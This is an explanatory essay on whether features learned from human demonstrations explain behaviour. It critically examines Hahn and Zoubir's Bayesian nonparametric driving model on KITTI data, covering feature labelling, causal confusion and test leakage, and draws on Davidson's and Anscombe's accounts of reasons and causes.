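# Can features learned from human demonstrations be read as explanations of behaviour?

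## What is a latent-feature policy model?

A latent-feature policy model is a statistical model of how someone acts. It learns from recordings of a person (sometimes an animal) responding to a series of situations, and it accounts for the actions with a few variables that it infers because the recordings don't contain them. Engineers use such models to copy skilled behaviour, for example in robotics and driving. Other researchers use them to understand behaviour. They describe the inferred variables in words and offer that description as the reason why the person acted as they did, or why a robot trained on the person's example acts as it does.

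In *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature and Policy Learning for Decision-Making*, Hahn and Zoubir (2017) fitted a model to a scene in which a driver follows another car on a single-lane road. The driver can't overtake, so he speeds up when the car ahead pulls away and brakes when it stops. A laser scanner on his car measures the surroundings several times a second, while other sensors record his acceleration.

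The recording is a demonstration, which is a sequence of situations and the actions someone took in them. The driver is the demonstrator. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation, or a probability for each possible action. For example, "brake whenever the gap is under ten metres" is a policy. A policy is usually written as π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s.

Imitation learning fits a policy directly to demonstrations. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, is ordinary supervised learning, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains. The policy outputs an action for each recorded situation, and a loss function measures how far that action is from the demonstrator's. Training adjusts the policy until the average loss is small, without taking into account what the demonstrator wanted.

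Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what the driver wanted. From demonstrations, it infers a reward function, a numerical score for situations and actions, that would make the behaviour sensible. The function might give the driver a small reward for going fast and a large penalty for getting close to another car. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the problem as ill-posed, since several reward functions can lead to the same best policy. For example, a driver who hangs back might care about safety or about fuel. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) lists inverse reinforcement learning as one branch of imitation learning, while Hahn and Zoubir treat the two as separate. Separating them is more useful here, because reading an explanation from a rule for acting is different from reading one from a statement of goals.

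A latent feature is a variable that is absent from the data but that the model infers to account for the data. The scanner returns far more numbers than any driver could attend to, and Hahn and Zoubir suggest that the driver works from some compact summary, such as the time it would take him to reach the other car. A gap of 30 metres closing at 5 metres per second leaves six seconds, and so does a gap of 60 metres closing at 10 metres per second. The scans look quite different, but the summary is the same, and quite possibly so is the decision to brake. If the model inferred something close to time-to-reach without being given it, that would be a latent feature.

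*Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2020) presents a latent-feature policy model in two parts. A function φ turns the situation s into a short list of features, x = φ(s), and a second rule picks the action from x alone. Other models pick the action a using both the situation and a hidden variable z, written π(a | s, z), where z might stand for a driver's habits.

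The model computes each feature as a number. A label is the description that a researcher or a language model attaches to a feature, such as "time to reach the car ahead". In most of these models, training does not link the number to its label.

Bewley and colleagues avoided the naming problem by starting with features whose meanings were already known and then selecting the useful ones. They studied simulated traffic in which a hand-written program, instead of a person, drove every vehicle. They generated 308 candidate features from eight elementary operations, such as finding the next vehicle ahead or subtracting one speed from another, and a decision tree selected among them. Each feature can be described by the operations used to build it. Even the smallest trees they evaluated predicted the program's actions with over 90 per cent accuracy on average. However, a tree can only use features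 that the researchers included in the list of candidates. When they substituted a plausible list that lacked information about junctions, accuracy fell, and the resulting trees failed badly at controlling the vehicles.

### Five places where latent features appear

Some models, including Hahn and Zoubir's driving model, fit situations and actions jointly. In their model, the same features must both reconstruct the scanner readings and predict what the driver does. Hahn and Zoubir argue for doing both at once because features learned from the readings alone might describe the road well but do little to distinguish braking from accelerating.

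Imitation learners with a hidden code address a different difficulty, that people do the same thing in different ways. In *InfoGAIL*, Li, Song and Ermon (2017) gave their policy an extra input with two possible values and trained it on human driving in a racing simulator. The training objective favours codes that a second network can recover from the resulting driving, so the policy can't simply ignore the input. After training on overtaking, one value corresponded to passing on the left and the other to passing on the right. On turns, the values corresponded to the inside and outside lanes. The researchers had not supplied these categories and named them only after looking at the results. For overtaking, the inferred code correctly sorted 81.9 per cent of the human driver's recorded moments, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In car following, a code might separate drivers who tailgate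 from those who hang back.

Other models represent the demonstrator's hidden beliefs. A doctor deciding whether to order a brain scan for a patient who may have Alzheimer's disease sees test results but never the state of the disease. In *Explaining by Imitating*, Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023) used records of 1,737 patients to infer how the decision-maker's belief shifts after each result, and which decision tends to go with which belief. The belief is a set of probabilities over normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment and dementia. Here too, the researchers chose the labels before fitting the model, taking the three states from medical practice. The method deliberately allows the inferred beliefs to be wrong about the disease, since doctors can be. For the driver, the equivalent belief would be how sure he is that the car ahead is about to stop.

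A latent action model learns from video, usually with no record of the actions. One part of the network infers a small code from a pair of frames, and another part rebuilds the later frame from the earlier one and the code. The hope is that a code this small will capture whatever the person in the video did between the two frames. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, prefer not to call the code a "latent action", so that readers don't confuse it with the real action. The approach is appealing because video is plentiful and records of actions are expensive. *ELA* (2026) describes a current use, in which codes inferred from video of people or robots are used to train a robot policy, and a decoder turns the codes into robot movements.

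In the remaining case, researchers extract features from a policy after it has been trained. A vision-language-action policy is a robot policy built on a model of images and text and trained largely on demonstrations in which people controlled the robot. Its internal activity is a long list of numbers that mean nothing individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this activity as a sum of a few features chosen from a large learned set. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that some features found this way respond to grasping and carrying across many tasks, but that most match memorised stretches of particular training demonstrations.

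### The driver and the copy

A feature might explain why the trained model acts as it does without explaining why the demonstrator acted, or the reverse.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example in which a driver's demonstrations include camera images of the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever he presses the brake. In the recordings, the light and braking go together almost perfectly. A policy that clones this driver can achieve a low training loss by braking when the light is on, but it will then drive terribly, because on the road the light stays off until the car brakes. The feature "brake light on" explains the copy's braking very well but none of the driver's. If someone switched the light on by hand, the copy would brake and the driver would carry on as before.

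A feature can also explain the driver's behaviour without affecting the copy's. The driver may have braked because the car ahead was slowing down, but the copy that relies on the light doesn't use that information.

A model designed for explanation doesn't entirely escape the problem. In Hahn and Zoubir's model, the features determine the predicted action by arithmetic, so it is true by construction that the model predicts braking because a certain feature is high. But the claim that the driver braked because of what that feature stands for is a hypothesis about a person. The model's arithmetic is no evidence for that hypothesis, beyond whatever evidence there is that the model fits.

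This confusion also occurs outside research on demonstrations. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, complain that work on interpretability often confuses two goals, auditing a model and learning about the part of the world it represents. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, describe a similar choice in measuring how much each input contributed to a prediction. They argue that the right choice depends on the application, using credit risk and biological discovery as their two cases.

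An analysis can describe the data accurately without explaining why the driver acted. Freiesleben and colleagues note that, without additional assumptions, this kind of analysis reveals only associations, and the brake light is strongly associated with braking even though it doesn't cause the driver to brake.

The five kinds of model tend to explain different things. Hahn and Zoubir aim to explain the driver, and Hüyük and colleagues the doctor. A sparse autoencoder takes the trained policy's activity as input, so its features primarily describe the policy. If a feature responds to a single memorised demonstration, that helps explain the robot's behaviour but not why the person at the controls moved the arm that way. Hidden codes for style relate to both the person and the policy, because they summarise differences between demonstrations and also control the policy's style. *Modeling Human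 Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) points out that InfoGAIL draws a code at random at the start of each run, so the style the policy adopts may not be that of the real driver it replaces. A later version infers the code from a stretch of that driver's driving.

### From numbers to reasons

Every interpretation of this kind takes three steps, even where the write-up presents them as one. The model infers numbers, someone labels them, and then someone offers the label as a reason for the behaviour.

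For the driver, the numbers might be a pattern of raised values in front of his car, a little closer than a moment earlier, and a high probability of braking. A researcher looks at a picture of the pattern and labels it "slower car ahead". The label leads to the explanation that he braked because the car ahead was slower. This sounds so reasonable that it is hard to notice the separate steps from pattern to label and from label to explanation.

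The inferred code may include information unrelated to the action. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) shows that this happens when a model is trained to reconstruct a future frame. In dashboard footage, for example, part of a code that supposedly means "brake" could instead represent an oncoming lorry.

People usually name a feature by reading the examples that activate it most strongly and writing down what they have in common, as *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes. The name can be wrong because the examples usually have several things in common. In a traffic jam, the slower car ahead is also near and has its brake lights on, so the same examples may fit all three descriptions. The name is a guess until someone tests it on recordings that weren't used to choose it. Ahmed and colleagues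 run this test and drop the names that fail.

A feature can be labelled correctly and still not be the reason for the driver's action. It may accurately track a slower car ahead when the driver is braking for a red light that the scanner couldn't detect. Hahn and Zoubir write that the features "can be regarded as causes for the observed decisions". Hüyük and colleagues are more careful. They don't claim that their method identifies an agent's real intentions, only that it gives an interpretable account of how the agent is effectively behaving.

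A later step can't correct an earlier mistake, even if the later step is sound. For example, if the numbers track the lorry, careful wording won't make them a reason for braking.

These concerns matter in practice because people intend to act on the explanations. Hüyük and colleagues propose using their method to audit clinical decisions. They estimate that 6.5 per cent of the patients show a pattern of late diagnosis and that 19 per cent of the scans may have been unnecessary. A hospital could use figures like these to question a doctor's judgement, even though they rest on beliefs that the model inferred and nobody observed.

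When a robot fails, it is hard to know what to repair. Ahmed and colleagues point out that if a gripper closes short of a bowl, an onlooker can't tell whether the error was in the policy's estimate of the bowl's position or in its timing of the grip. They find out by checking which named features were active, so a wrong name would lead an engineer to fix the wrong thing.

Misinterpretation matters even more in inverse reinforcement learning, because the inferred quantity represents what a person wants. If a driver-assistance system inferred that the driver who hangs back wants to save fuel, it might move his car close behind a lorry, where there is less air resistance. He would be horrified if he had been hanging back for safety.

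## How does such a model explain a driver's behaviour?

Hahn and Zoubir's 2017 driving model contains no neural network, so a reader can follow every step from the laser scan to the reason given for the driver's action. It is an early and explicit example of treating learned features as the causes of a person's decisions.

### From a laser scan to an action

The recordings come from KITTI, a public collection of drives in and around Karlsruhe. Geiger, Lenz and colleagues describe the car in *Vision meets Robotics*. It was a VW station wagon fitted with cameras, a satellite navigation unit and a laser scanner that turns ten times a second. Each turn yields about 120,000 points.

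Hahn and Zoubir reduced each turn of the scanner to a grid of 21 by 65 cells laid over the road around the car. The grid is six metres wide, and in the first of their two scenes it runs from 10 metres behind the car to 30 metres ahead. Each cell holds the greatest height the scanner measured there. A single grid can't show movement, so they joined each one to the grid from a tenth of a second earlier, giving 2,730 numbers per observation. They took the actions from the car's measured acceleration, labelling each moment as accelerating, slowing down, keeping a constant speed or changing lane to the right.

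The model treats every observation as a weighted sum of a few pictures, plus random noise:

z = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + noise

Here z is the observation. Each f is a feature, a picture of the road made of 2,730 non-negative numbers. Each coefficient c lies between 0 and 1 and gives the strength of its picture in the scan. The model's assumptions favour coefficients of zero, so only a few pictures should be needed at any moment. A scan with a car ahead and a van behind might be 0.9 times a picture of the car plus 0.4 times a picture of the van.

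Each feature also has its own action probabilities, written p₁(a), p₂(a) and so on. The policy averages them, using the coefficients as weights:

P(a) = (c₁p₁(a) + c₂p₂(a) + …) / (c₁ + c₂ + …)

Suppose two features are present. The first is a picture of a slow car close ahead, with a coefficient of 0.6 and probabilities of 0.9 for slowing down, 0.1 for constant speed and 0 for accelerating. The second is a picture of open road further on, with a coefficient of 0.2 and probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for the same actions. The weighted sum for slowing down is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.56. For constant speed it is 0.10, and for accelerating 0.14. Dividing by the total weight of 0.8 gives 70 per cent, 12.5 per cent and 17.5 per cent, so the model predicts that the driver will slow down. If the second coefficient rose to 1, accelerating would become the most likely action, at 44 per cent compared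 with 40 per cent for slowing down.

This kind of explanation is attractive because anyone can see how much each picture contributed to the prediction and work out what would have changed it. The features are also shared across actions. If Hahn and Zoubir had sorted the frames by action first and learned features for each group separately, they would have needed a separate picture of a van behind the car for every action the driver took while it was there.

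However, because the model averages over features, it can fail to predict behaviour that depends on a combination of them. Suppose that one feature shows a car close ahead and another shows a car slowing down, and that each is associated mostly with constant speed because drivers tolerate either on its own. No weighting of the two can then make braking the most likely action, even though people brake when a close car slows down. The model can only predict braking here by learning another feature that shows a close car slowing down. Hahn and Zoubir acknowledge that assuming a linear relation between features and policies is a weakness.

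For a similar reason, the model can't learn the time to reach the car ahead as a single feature, even though that quantity is the paper's example of what a driver might use. Two cars can be the same number of seconds away but at different distances, so they fill different cells of the grid and the model needs a different picture for each. Its features are closer to a set of typical scenes than to the compact quantities that motivated the model.

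### How many pictures?

Hahn and Zoubir did not fix the number of features in advance. *The Indian Buffet Process* (Griffiths and Ghahramani, 2011) explains why one might leave it open. The usual alternative is to try several numbers and keep the one that performs best, which assumes that a single finite set of features describes the data correctly.

The Indian buffet process is a prior, a set of probabilities that a model starts from before it is fitted to data. *Bayesian nonparametric latent feature models* (Ghahramani, Griffiths and Sollich, 2006) describes it as a queue of customers at a buffet with infinitely many dishes. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, α on average. Customer number i then takes each dish that m earlier customers have tried with probability m / (β + i − 1), and adds some new dishes, αβ / (β + i − 1) on average. With α = 2 and β = 1, the third customer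 has a two-thirds probability of taking a dish that both earlier customers chose. The third customer also adds two-thirds of a new dish on average, while the hundredth adds only 0.02, so the number of dishes in use can always grow, but it grows more and more slowly.

In the driving model, the dishes are features and the customers are the cells of the grid, not the frames of the recording. A cell takes a dish when that feature's picture contains something in that cell. Oddly, the expected number of features therefore depends on how finely the researchers divide up the road, not on how long the drive lasts. With α = 2 and β = 1, a grid of 2,730 cells gives about 17 expected features before any fitting.

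The number of features can then rise or fall with the recording, from which Hahn and Zoubir also infer α and β. But the final number partly reflects their choices, because they changed one setting for the driving data to reduce the expected number and merged any two features whose pictures had a correlation above 0.9.

Hahn and Zoubir fitted everything by Gibbs sampling. Griffiths and Ghahramani describe this as drawing each unknown quantity in turn from its probability distribution, given the current values of all the others. The procedure starts with a single feature. Each pass redraws the noise level, the coefficients, the pictures and the action probabilities, and sometimes proposes a new feature. After enough passes, each one yields a complete candidate account of the drive. Hahn and Zoubir ran 500 passes on the driving data and report that the results settled after about 100. They kept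 the most probable candidate to get features that a person could look at.

The procedure works well on data that actually consist of overlapping pictures. Ghahramani and colleagues made 100 small images by combining four shapes at random and adding heavy noise, and their sampler recovered the four shapes without being given the number in advance.

Hahn and Zoubir ran a similar check with actions included. They generated 100 artificial observations of 30 numbers each, with four possible actions, then fitted the model to 80 of them and predicted the actions for the other 20. They varied the number of true features from 5 to 18, and made the signal between ten and a thousand times as strong as the noise. With fewer than 15 features and little noise, accuracy was above 90 per cent. With many features and strong noise, it fell to slightly below 70 per cent. When there were 18 true features, the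 estimated number was off by four on average even at moderate noise levels. They attributed this partly to examples that fewer features could explain. The fitting procedure did well, but these results don't show whether drivers decide by mixing pictures, because the artificial data came from distributions much like the ones the model assumes.

### What Hahn and Zoubir saw in the features

In the first KITTI scene, the single-lane drive, the driver follows another car through a traffic jam for a little over half a minute. The model inferred 31 features. Hahn and Zoubir published pictures of nine, three for each action, and labelled them with letters. Next to each picture they plotted the difference between its two grids. In these plots, a car pulling away produces the reverse of the pattern produced by a car getting closer.

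They interpret features A1 and A2 as a car ahead that is much faster, so the driver accelerates. A3 is also associated with accelerating, but they interpret it as a car ahead that is slowing down, far enough away that the driver "has not yet decided to reduce the speed".

For slowing down, D1 and D2 show a slower car ahead. D3 shows the car ahead accelerating, and the explanation given is that the driver slows because the two cars are close together. For constant speed, C1 and C2 show a car travelling at about the same speed as the driver, and C3 shows an empty road where the driver has no need to change speed.

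The second scene includes a lane change on a two-lane road. The model inferred 17 features, and Hahn and Zoubir show three. One is a rotated view with two vehicles behind, which is associated with changing lanes. Another shows one vehicle behind and one in the left lane, and is associated with constant speed, which they attribute to dense traffic. The third shows a free lane, which they say motivates the driver to accelerate.

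They tested the model's predictions on a held-out fifth of the frames. It was right on 74.32 per cent in the traffic jam and 73.33 per cent in the lane-change scene. They also published the full counts of correct and incorrect predictions, so anyone can check the readings action by action.

| Scene | What the driver did | Test frames | Predicted correctly | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
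| Traffic jam | Accelerated | 34 | 28 | 5 constant speed, 1 slowing down |
| Traffic jam | Slowed down | 22 | 15 | 6 accelerating, 1 constant speed |
| Traffic jam | Kept a constant speed | 18 | 12 | 4 accelerating, 2 slowing down |
| Lane change | Changed lane | 29 | 29 | none |
| Lane change | Kept a constant speed | 18 | 12 | 6 changing lane |
| Lane change | Accelerated | 13 | 3 | 7 constant speed, 3 changing lane |

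### Do the predictions support the readings?

An accuracy of 74 per cent needs to be compared with what simple guessing would achieve. In the traffic jam, always guessing "accelerating" would be right on 34 of the 74 test frames, or 46 per cent. In the other scene, always guessing "changing lane" would be right on 29 of 60, or 48 per cent. The model does much better than either rule. In the traffic jam, it also gets at least two-thirds of the frames for each action right, so its score doesn't come from one easy action. These results show that the features contain information about what the driver was doing.

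The model's errors are harder to reconcile with reading its features as the driver's reasons. Hahn and Zoubir write that it mistakes slowing down for accelerating "in few cases", but it does so in six cases out of 22, more than a quarter. If the features had captured his reasons for braking, this is the error one would least expect.

The explanation of the lane-change scene is worse. One of the model's features is supposed to show the free lane that led the driver to accelerate, yet the model recognised only 3 of the 13 frames in which he did so. It predicted acceleration only in those three frames, so the free lane may go with acceleration in some cases. But the feature can't explain much about why this driver accelerated in general, because the model missed the other ten frames. Excluding the 29 lane-change frames, the model was right on 15 of the remaining 31. Someone who knew that those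 frames contained no lane change could have been right on 18 by guessing "constant speed" every time.

The model was most successful with the lane changes themselves, all of which it predicted correctly. Hahn and Zoubir explain that the picture for this action is rotated because the driver is already carrying out the manoeuvre. When a car turns towards the next lane, everything around it appears to turn the other way. The feature is therefore an effect of changing lane. It is an excellent sign that a lane change is under way, but it has the weakest claim of any of the features to be a cause, because it can't be the reason the driver began the manoeuvre.

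The number of lane-change frames in the test set, 29 of 60, is also puzzling. Hahn and Zoubir date the manoeuvre to frames 158 to 220, which is 63 frames. If the test set is a random fifth of the scene, the scene has about 300 frames, and about 13 of the test frames should come from the lane change. Perhaps the label covers more frames than the text describes.

An empty road is used to explain two different actions. In the traffic jam, C3 shows an empty road, which is read as giving the driver no need to change speed. In the other scene, an empty road is read as his reason to accelerate. Both readings are sensible, because a driver who has already reached the speed he wants will hold it on an empty road, while a driver below that speed will accelerate. The picture alone therefore doesn't explain either action, since one also needs to know how fast he was going. The KITTI recordings include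 the car's speed, but Hahn and Zoubir did not put it into the observations.

### A close car that pulls away

In A3 and D3, the driver does the opposite of what one would expect, accelerating when the car ahead slows and slowing down when it accelerates. Hahn and Zoubir appeal to distance to explain both cases.

The appeal is reasonable as a piece of common sense about driving, and standard models of traffic agree with it. *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data* (2008) gives the formula for one of them, the Intelligent Driver Model. In that model a driver brakes whenever the gap to the car ahead is smaller than a desired gap:

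desired gap = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here s₀ is a minimum distance, v is the driver's own speed and T is the time gap he likes to keep. Δv is the speed at which he is closing on the car ahead, a is his maximum acceleration and b is the braking he finds comfortable. Take a driver doing 10 metres per second with s₀ = 2 metres, T = 1.5 seconds, and a and b both 1 metre per second squared. If the car ahead is 2 metres per second faster, Δv is −2 and the desired gap is 2 + 15 − 10 = 7 metres. At a gap of 5 metres he brakes, although the car ahead is pulling away. At 15 metres he accelerates, unless he is already near the speed he wants.

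So a driver could behave as the reading of D3 describes, but that doesn't show that this driver did. Hahn and Zoubir give no distance for D3 or A3, and they don't say what counts as close. Without a threshold, distance can be used to defend any reading. A feature for slowing down fits the obvious explanation if it shows a slower car and the explanation from distance if it shows a faster one, so no picture of a car ahead could have counted against the account.

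The readings also go beyond what the pictures show. Two grids show where the car ahead was at two moments, which is enough to estimate whether the gap was growing or shrinking. It would take at least three grids to tell whether that car was accelerating or slowing down.

The driver's own car also changes the gap. If both cars are travelling at the same steady speed and the driver brakes, the gap starts to grow, and the scanner records what it would have recorded if the car ahead had accelerated. If he accelerates instead, the gap shrinks, as it would if the car ahead had slowed down. These are the patterns in D3 and A3, so both features could show how the driver's own braking and accelerating changed the scan. That would explain the patterns without mentioning distance, but the features would then be results of his actions rather than reasons for them. The published pictures fit either account,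 and choosing between them would take a separate test.

Small changes in the gap are hard to see. The cells in the first scene are about 0.6 metres long and the frames are a tenth of a second apart. By Hahn and Zoubir's calculation, the two cars' speeds must differ by more than 6 metres per second, or about 22 kilometres per hour, before the grid can resolve the difference. In the second scene the cells are twice as long and the figure is 12 metres per second, or 43 kilometres per hour, on roads where they give the usual limit as 50. A smaller difference will show up in some frames, when the car ahead crosses the edge of a cell, but not in many others. C1 and C2, which supposedly show a car moving at a similar speed, might equally show one that the driver was catching up at 15 kilometres per hour, when many people would brake. The limitation comes from the coarse grid and not from the scanner,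 whose accuracy Geiger and colleagues put at 2 centimetres.

Hahn and Zoubir chose the nine features they show by their confidence in each feature's policy, so they picked the features most exclusively tied to one action. This makes the pictures clear, but it also guarantees that each one will seem to belong to its action, whatever the other 22 features look like. A feature can have very concentrated action probabilities and still be present in only a few frames. The selection also hides one of the model's advantages, which is that several actions can share a feature, because a shared feature will have spread-out probabilities and will not be selected.

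Hahn and Zoubir report that the driver stopped once in the traffic jam. D1, D2 and D3 may therefore represent different moments of that one stop, as the gap closed and opened again. One stop would be very little evidence of why this driver brakes.

### A test drawn from the same drive

The accuracy figures are also problematic because Hahn and Zoubir chose the test frames at random from the same recordings they used for fitting. At ten frames a second, a test frame looks almost the same as the frames just before and after it, and the driver is nearly always doing the same thing in all three.

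Four-fifths of the frames were used for fitting, so there is about a 96 per cent chance that at least one neighbour of a test frame was among them. Each observation contains the current grid and the previous one, so a test observation shares one grid with the observation before it and the other with the observation after it. In about 64 per cent of cases both neighbours were used for fitting, so the model had already been fitted to every number in the test observation.

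*Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) gives this situation, where consecutive frames of a driving video are split between training and test sets, as an example of data leakage. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) explains more generally that randomly splitting time-ordered data puts related observations in both sets, and that this overlap affects the test score without any visible sign.

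Splitting recordings at random raises some models' scores much more than others'. *TEMPEST* (Musgrove, Powers et al., 2026) studied a different task, recognising which of 45 people is driving. With a random split, every model tested scored about 99 per cent. When the models were trained on the first 80 per cent of each drive and tested on the rest, one fell from 99.89 per cent to 33.35, while another fell only from 99.99 to 91.21. These numbers don't carry over to predicting a driver's actions, but they show that we can't work out from a score on a random split how well a model would do on the next stretch of road.

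A more demanding comparison for Hahn and Zoubir's model, which they don't report, would be a rule that copies the action from the nearest frame used for fitting. The rule would be wrong only around the moments when the driver switched actions. These are few in half a minute of traffic, so the rule would very probably beat 74 per cent while explaining nothing. The comparison would favour the model in one respect, because a model that had simply memorised the frames would have scored higher than this one did. The 31 features do summarise the drive. But there is about one feature for every ten frames used in fitting, or one for each second of driving, so many of them could summarise particular seconds, like the memorised stretches that Swann and colleagues found in robot policies.

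### How much should the action count?

Hahn and Zoubir fitted scans and actions together so that the features would help distinguish between actions. This didn't work as intended in high dimensions. The fitting procedure compares candidates by summing the log probabilities they assign to the data, and each observation contributes 2,730 terms for the scan but only one for the action.

Suppose a change to the coefficients improves the fit to every cell by 0.01 on this scale. These improvements add up to about 27. If the same change lowers the probability of the driver's actual action from 0.9 to 0.1, the fit to that action worsens by only 2.2. The procedure will nearly always accept such a change, so the features will end up describing the road and reflecting almost nothing of what the driver did.

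Hahn and Zoubir addressed this by multiplying the action term by the number of values in the observation, as if the driver had performed the same action 2,730 times at once. A value of 2.2 becomes about 6,000. They say that this improved predictions significantly and that the model could still reconstruct the scans, though they don't give the accuracy without the change. The change is practical and they are open about it, but it makes the features depend on a weight that the researchers chose. That weight affects whether the pictures describe the traffic or whatever separates the driver's actions.

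Hughes, Weiner and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction-Constrained Training for Semi-Supervised Mixture and Topic Models*, found that the same remedy can still lead to poor predictions in a related family of models, however large the weight. Their smallest example has six points, numbered 1 to 6, of which 2, 4 and 5 are positive and the rest negative. The task is to describe the points with two bell curves and use the curves to predict which points are positive. With a very large weight on the answers, the fit gives one curve to the positive points and the other to the negative ones. These curves overlap so much that the model gets two of the six points wrong. A narrow curve around 4 and 5, with a broad one for everything else, gets only one wrong.

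Hughes and colleagues identify a problem with the fitting procedure. It uses the answers to decide which curve a point belongs to, but the model has only the point when it makes a prediction. They propose a different objective, which is to describe the data as well as possible while keeping prediction errors below a set limit.

During fitting, the procedure sets the coefficients for each frame using both the scan and the recorded action. If the driver braked in that frame, the features associated with braking will tend to be high partly because he braked, so it would be circular to give those features as the reason he braked. The test frames avoid this problem because their coefficients come from the scan alone, but on those frames the model misclassified braking as accelerating six times.

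### Nobody asked the driver

Hahn and Zoubir connect their idea with psychological research on how people discover "latent causes". In Yael Niv's account of that research, a latent cause is hidden information about a task, such as its context, that the learner infers in order to act well. But the features in the driving model are things that researchers infer about the driver, and studies of how people learn don't show that a driver had those features in mind.

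Geiger and colleagues made the KITTI recordings to improve computer vision, so they had no reason to question the driver or have him describe what he was doing as he drove. Their files contain images, laser scans, positions, speeds and accelerations, along with boxes drawn around the other vehicles. The boxes could at least show how far away the car ahead was when D3 was active. The files don't record what the driver was looking at or why he braked.

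## What would make a learned feature the reason for an action?

Hahn and Zoubir wrote that a free lane motivated the driver to accelerate. Someone who labels a feature "empty lane" and explains his behaviour with it could be making any of four claims, which need progressively stronger evidence:

- The pattern claim: when the feature is strong, the lane really is empty.
- The predictive claim: the feature helps to predict what the driver does in new recordings.
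- The causal claim: emptying the lane would make the driver accelerate. If the claim is about the trained model, it says that raising the feature would make the model predict acceleration.
- The reason claim: the driver took account of the empty lane and accelerated because of it.

The pattern claim can be true while the predictive claim is false. A feature might respond only to empty lanes, but if the driver is just as likely to hold his speed in an empty lane as to accelerate, the feature doesn't help predict what he will do. The lane-change scene came close to this, since the model missed most of the frames in which he accelerated.

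A feature can also predict an action well without representing its cause. Suppose traffic thins out at the edge of town, where the speed limit rises from 50 to 70. The driver speeds up because of the sign. An empty lane predicts the acceleration very well, but if someone cleared the lane half a kilometre before the sign, the driver would stay at 50.

Finally, the empty lane might affect his speed without being his reason for driving faster. Emptying the lane would leave him no car to pace himself against, and he might creep up from 50 to 58 without noticing.

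### Having a reason and acting for it

Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), is the standard account of what it adds to call something the reason for an action. Davidson observes that a person can have a reason for doing something and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose the driver wants to get home, sees that the lane is free and knows that going faster would get him there sooner. He accelerates, but only because a van is close behind him and flashing its lights. Explaining his action by the free lane would be wrong, even though the explanation would be sensible and accurate about his wants and beliefs.

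For Davidson, a reason consists of a "pro attitude" towards some kind of action, such as wanting to do it or thinking it a duty, and a belief that the action in question is of that kind. This pair must also cause the action. Without causation, he argues, we cannot explain the word "because" in "he accelerated because he wanted to get home", or distinguish the reason the driver acted on from a reason he merely had.

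"Empty lane" is a fact about the road, not an attitude or a belief. Citing it could still explain the action, because people often mention only part of a reason when the rest is obvious. In Davidson's example, a sailor who says that he is easing the jib to stop the mainsail from backing doesn't need to add that he wants to stop it. But the missing part has to be something definite, and the scans don't show whether the driver wanted to get home sooner, keep up with the traffic or stop someone from cutting in.

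The word "accelerating" is also too vague, because a reason explains an action only under some description. Davidson describes flipping a switch, which turns on a light and also, unknown to him, alerts a prowler. His wish for light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, even though he did both in a single action. Hahn and Zoubir took drivers' actions from the car's measured acceleration, which could be the same when a driver moves up to close a gap and when his car picks up speed on a hill while he looks for his sunglasses. In the second case, he isn't speeding up for a reason.

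Davidson also points out that what we later call the reason was often, at the time, one consideration among many. A theory that predicts actions from reasons would have to weigh those reasons against each other. The driving model takes a weighted average over features, but the weights measure how strongly each picture appears in the scan, not how much it mattered to the driver.

Davidson's argument helps Hahn and Zoubir in one respect, because he denies that a causal explanation needs a law that would let us predict similar cases. We can be certain that a rock broke a window without knowing which blows break which windows. So the driver may have accelerated because of the free lane on one occasion even if free lanes predict little about him in general. A poor test score doesn't refute a claim about that occasion. But someone who saw the rock hit the window has evidence about that window.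 Hahn and Zoubir's only evidence was the pattern across many frames, so when the pattern predicts badly, they have little support for the explanation.

Davidson acknowledges that causing an action may not be enough to make something the reason for it. The sight of the free lane and the thought of home might excite the driver so much that his foot jerks down on the pedal. His belief and desire would then have caused the car to speed up, but he wouldn't have sped up for that reason.

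The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates three uses of the word "reason" that are easy to confuse here. A normative, or justifying, reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is the consideration the person acts on. An explanatory reason explains the action, whether or not the person considered it. For example, Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. She has been faithful, so there is no fact of infidelity to favour the murder. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, and the explanatory reason is his belief in it.

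The scanner records the road, not what the driver believes about it. If low sun hides a motorcycle from him, he may accelerate because he thinks the lane is empty, even though the scanner detects the motorcycle and the "empty lane" feature stays low. Conversely, an empty lane gives him a good reason to accelerate even if he is looking at the radio and doesn't notice it. A researcher who picks the label that makes an action look sensible has found a justifying reason, but needs further evidence to show that it motivated the action.

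### Anscombe's order

Davidson was arguing against philosophers who held that reasons aren't causes, and he lists Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) among their works. Anscombe discusses Aristotle's practical syllogism, which is reasoning that leads from something desirable to an action. She finds it interesting because it describes "an order which is there" whenever people act with intentions. She thinks it would generally be absurd to treat it as a description of what goes on in someone's mind.

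A driver presses the pedal to go faster, goes faster to get home, and wants to get home to eat with his children. On a view like Anscombe's, we explain the pedal press by showing its place in this order of purposes, without having to find an inner event that moved his foot.

Davidson agrees that a reason places an action in a larger pattern. He objects that the pattern contains both the reason and the action, so pointing to it doesn't explain how they are connected. The driver with the van behind him fits the pattern of a man hurrying home. A defender of Anscombe could answer that the driver's other behaviour would reveal a different order, for instance if he slowed down again as soon as the van turned off.

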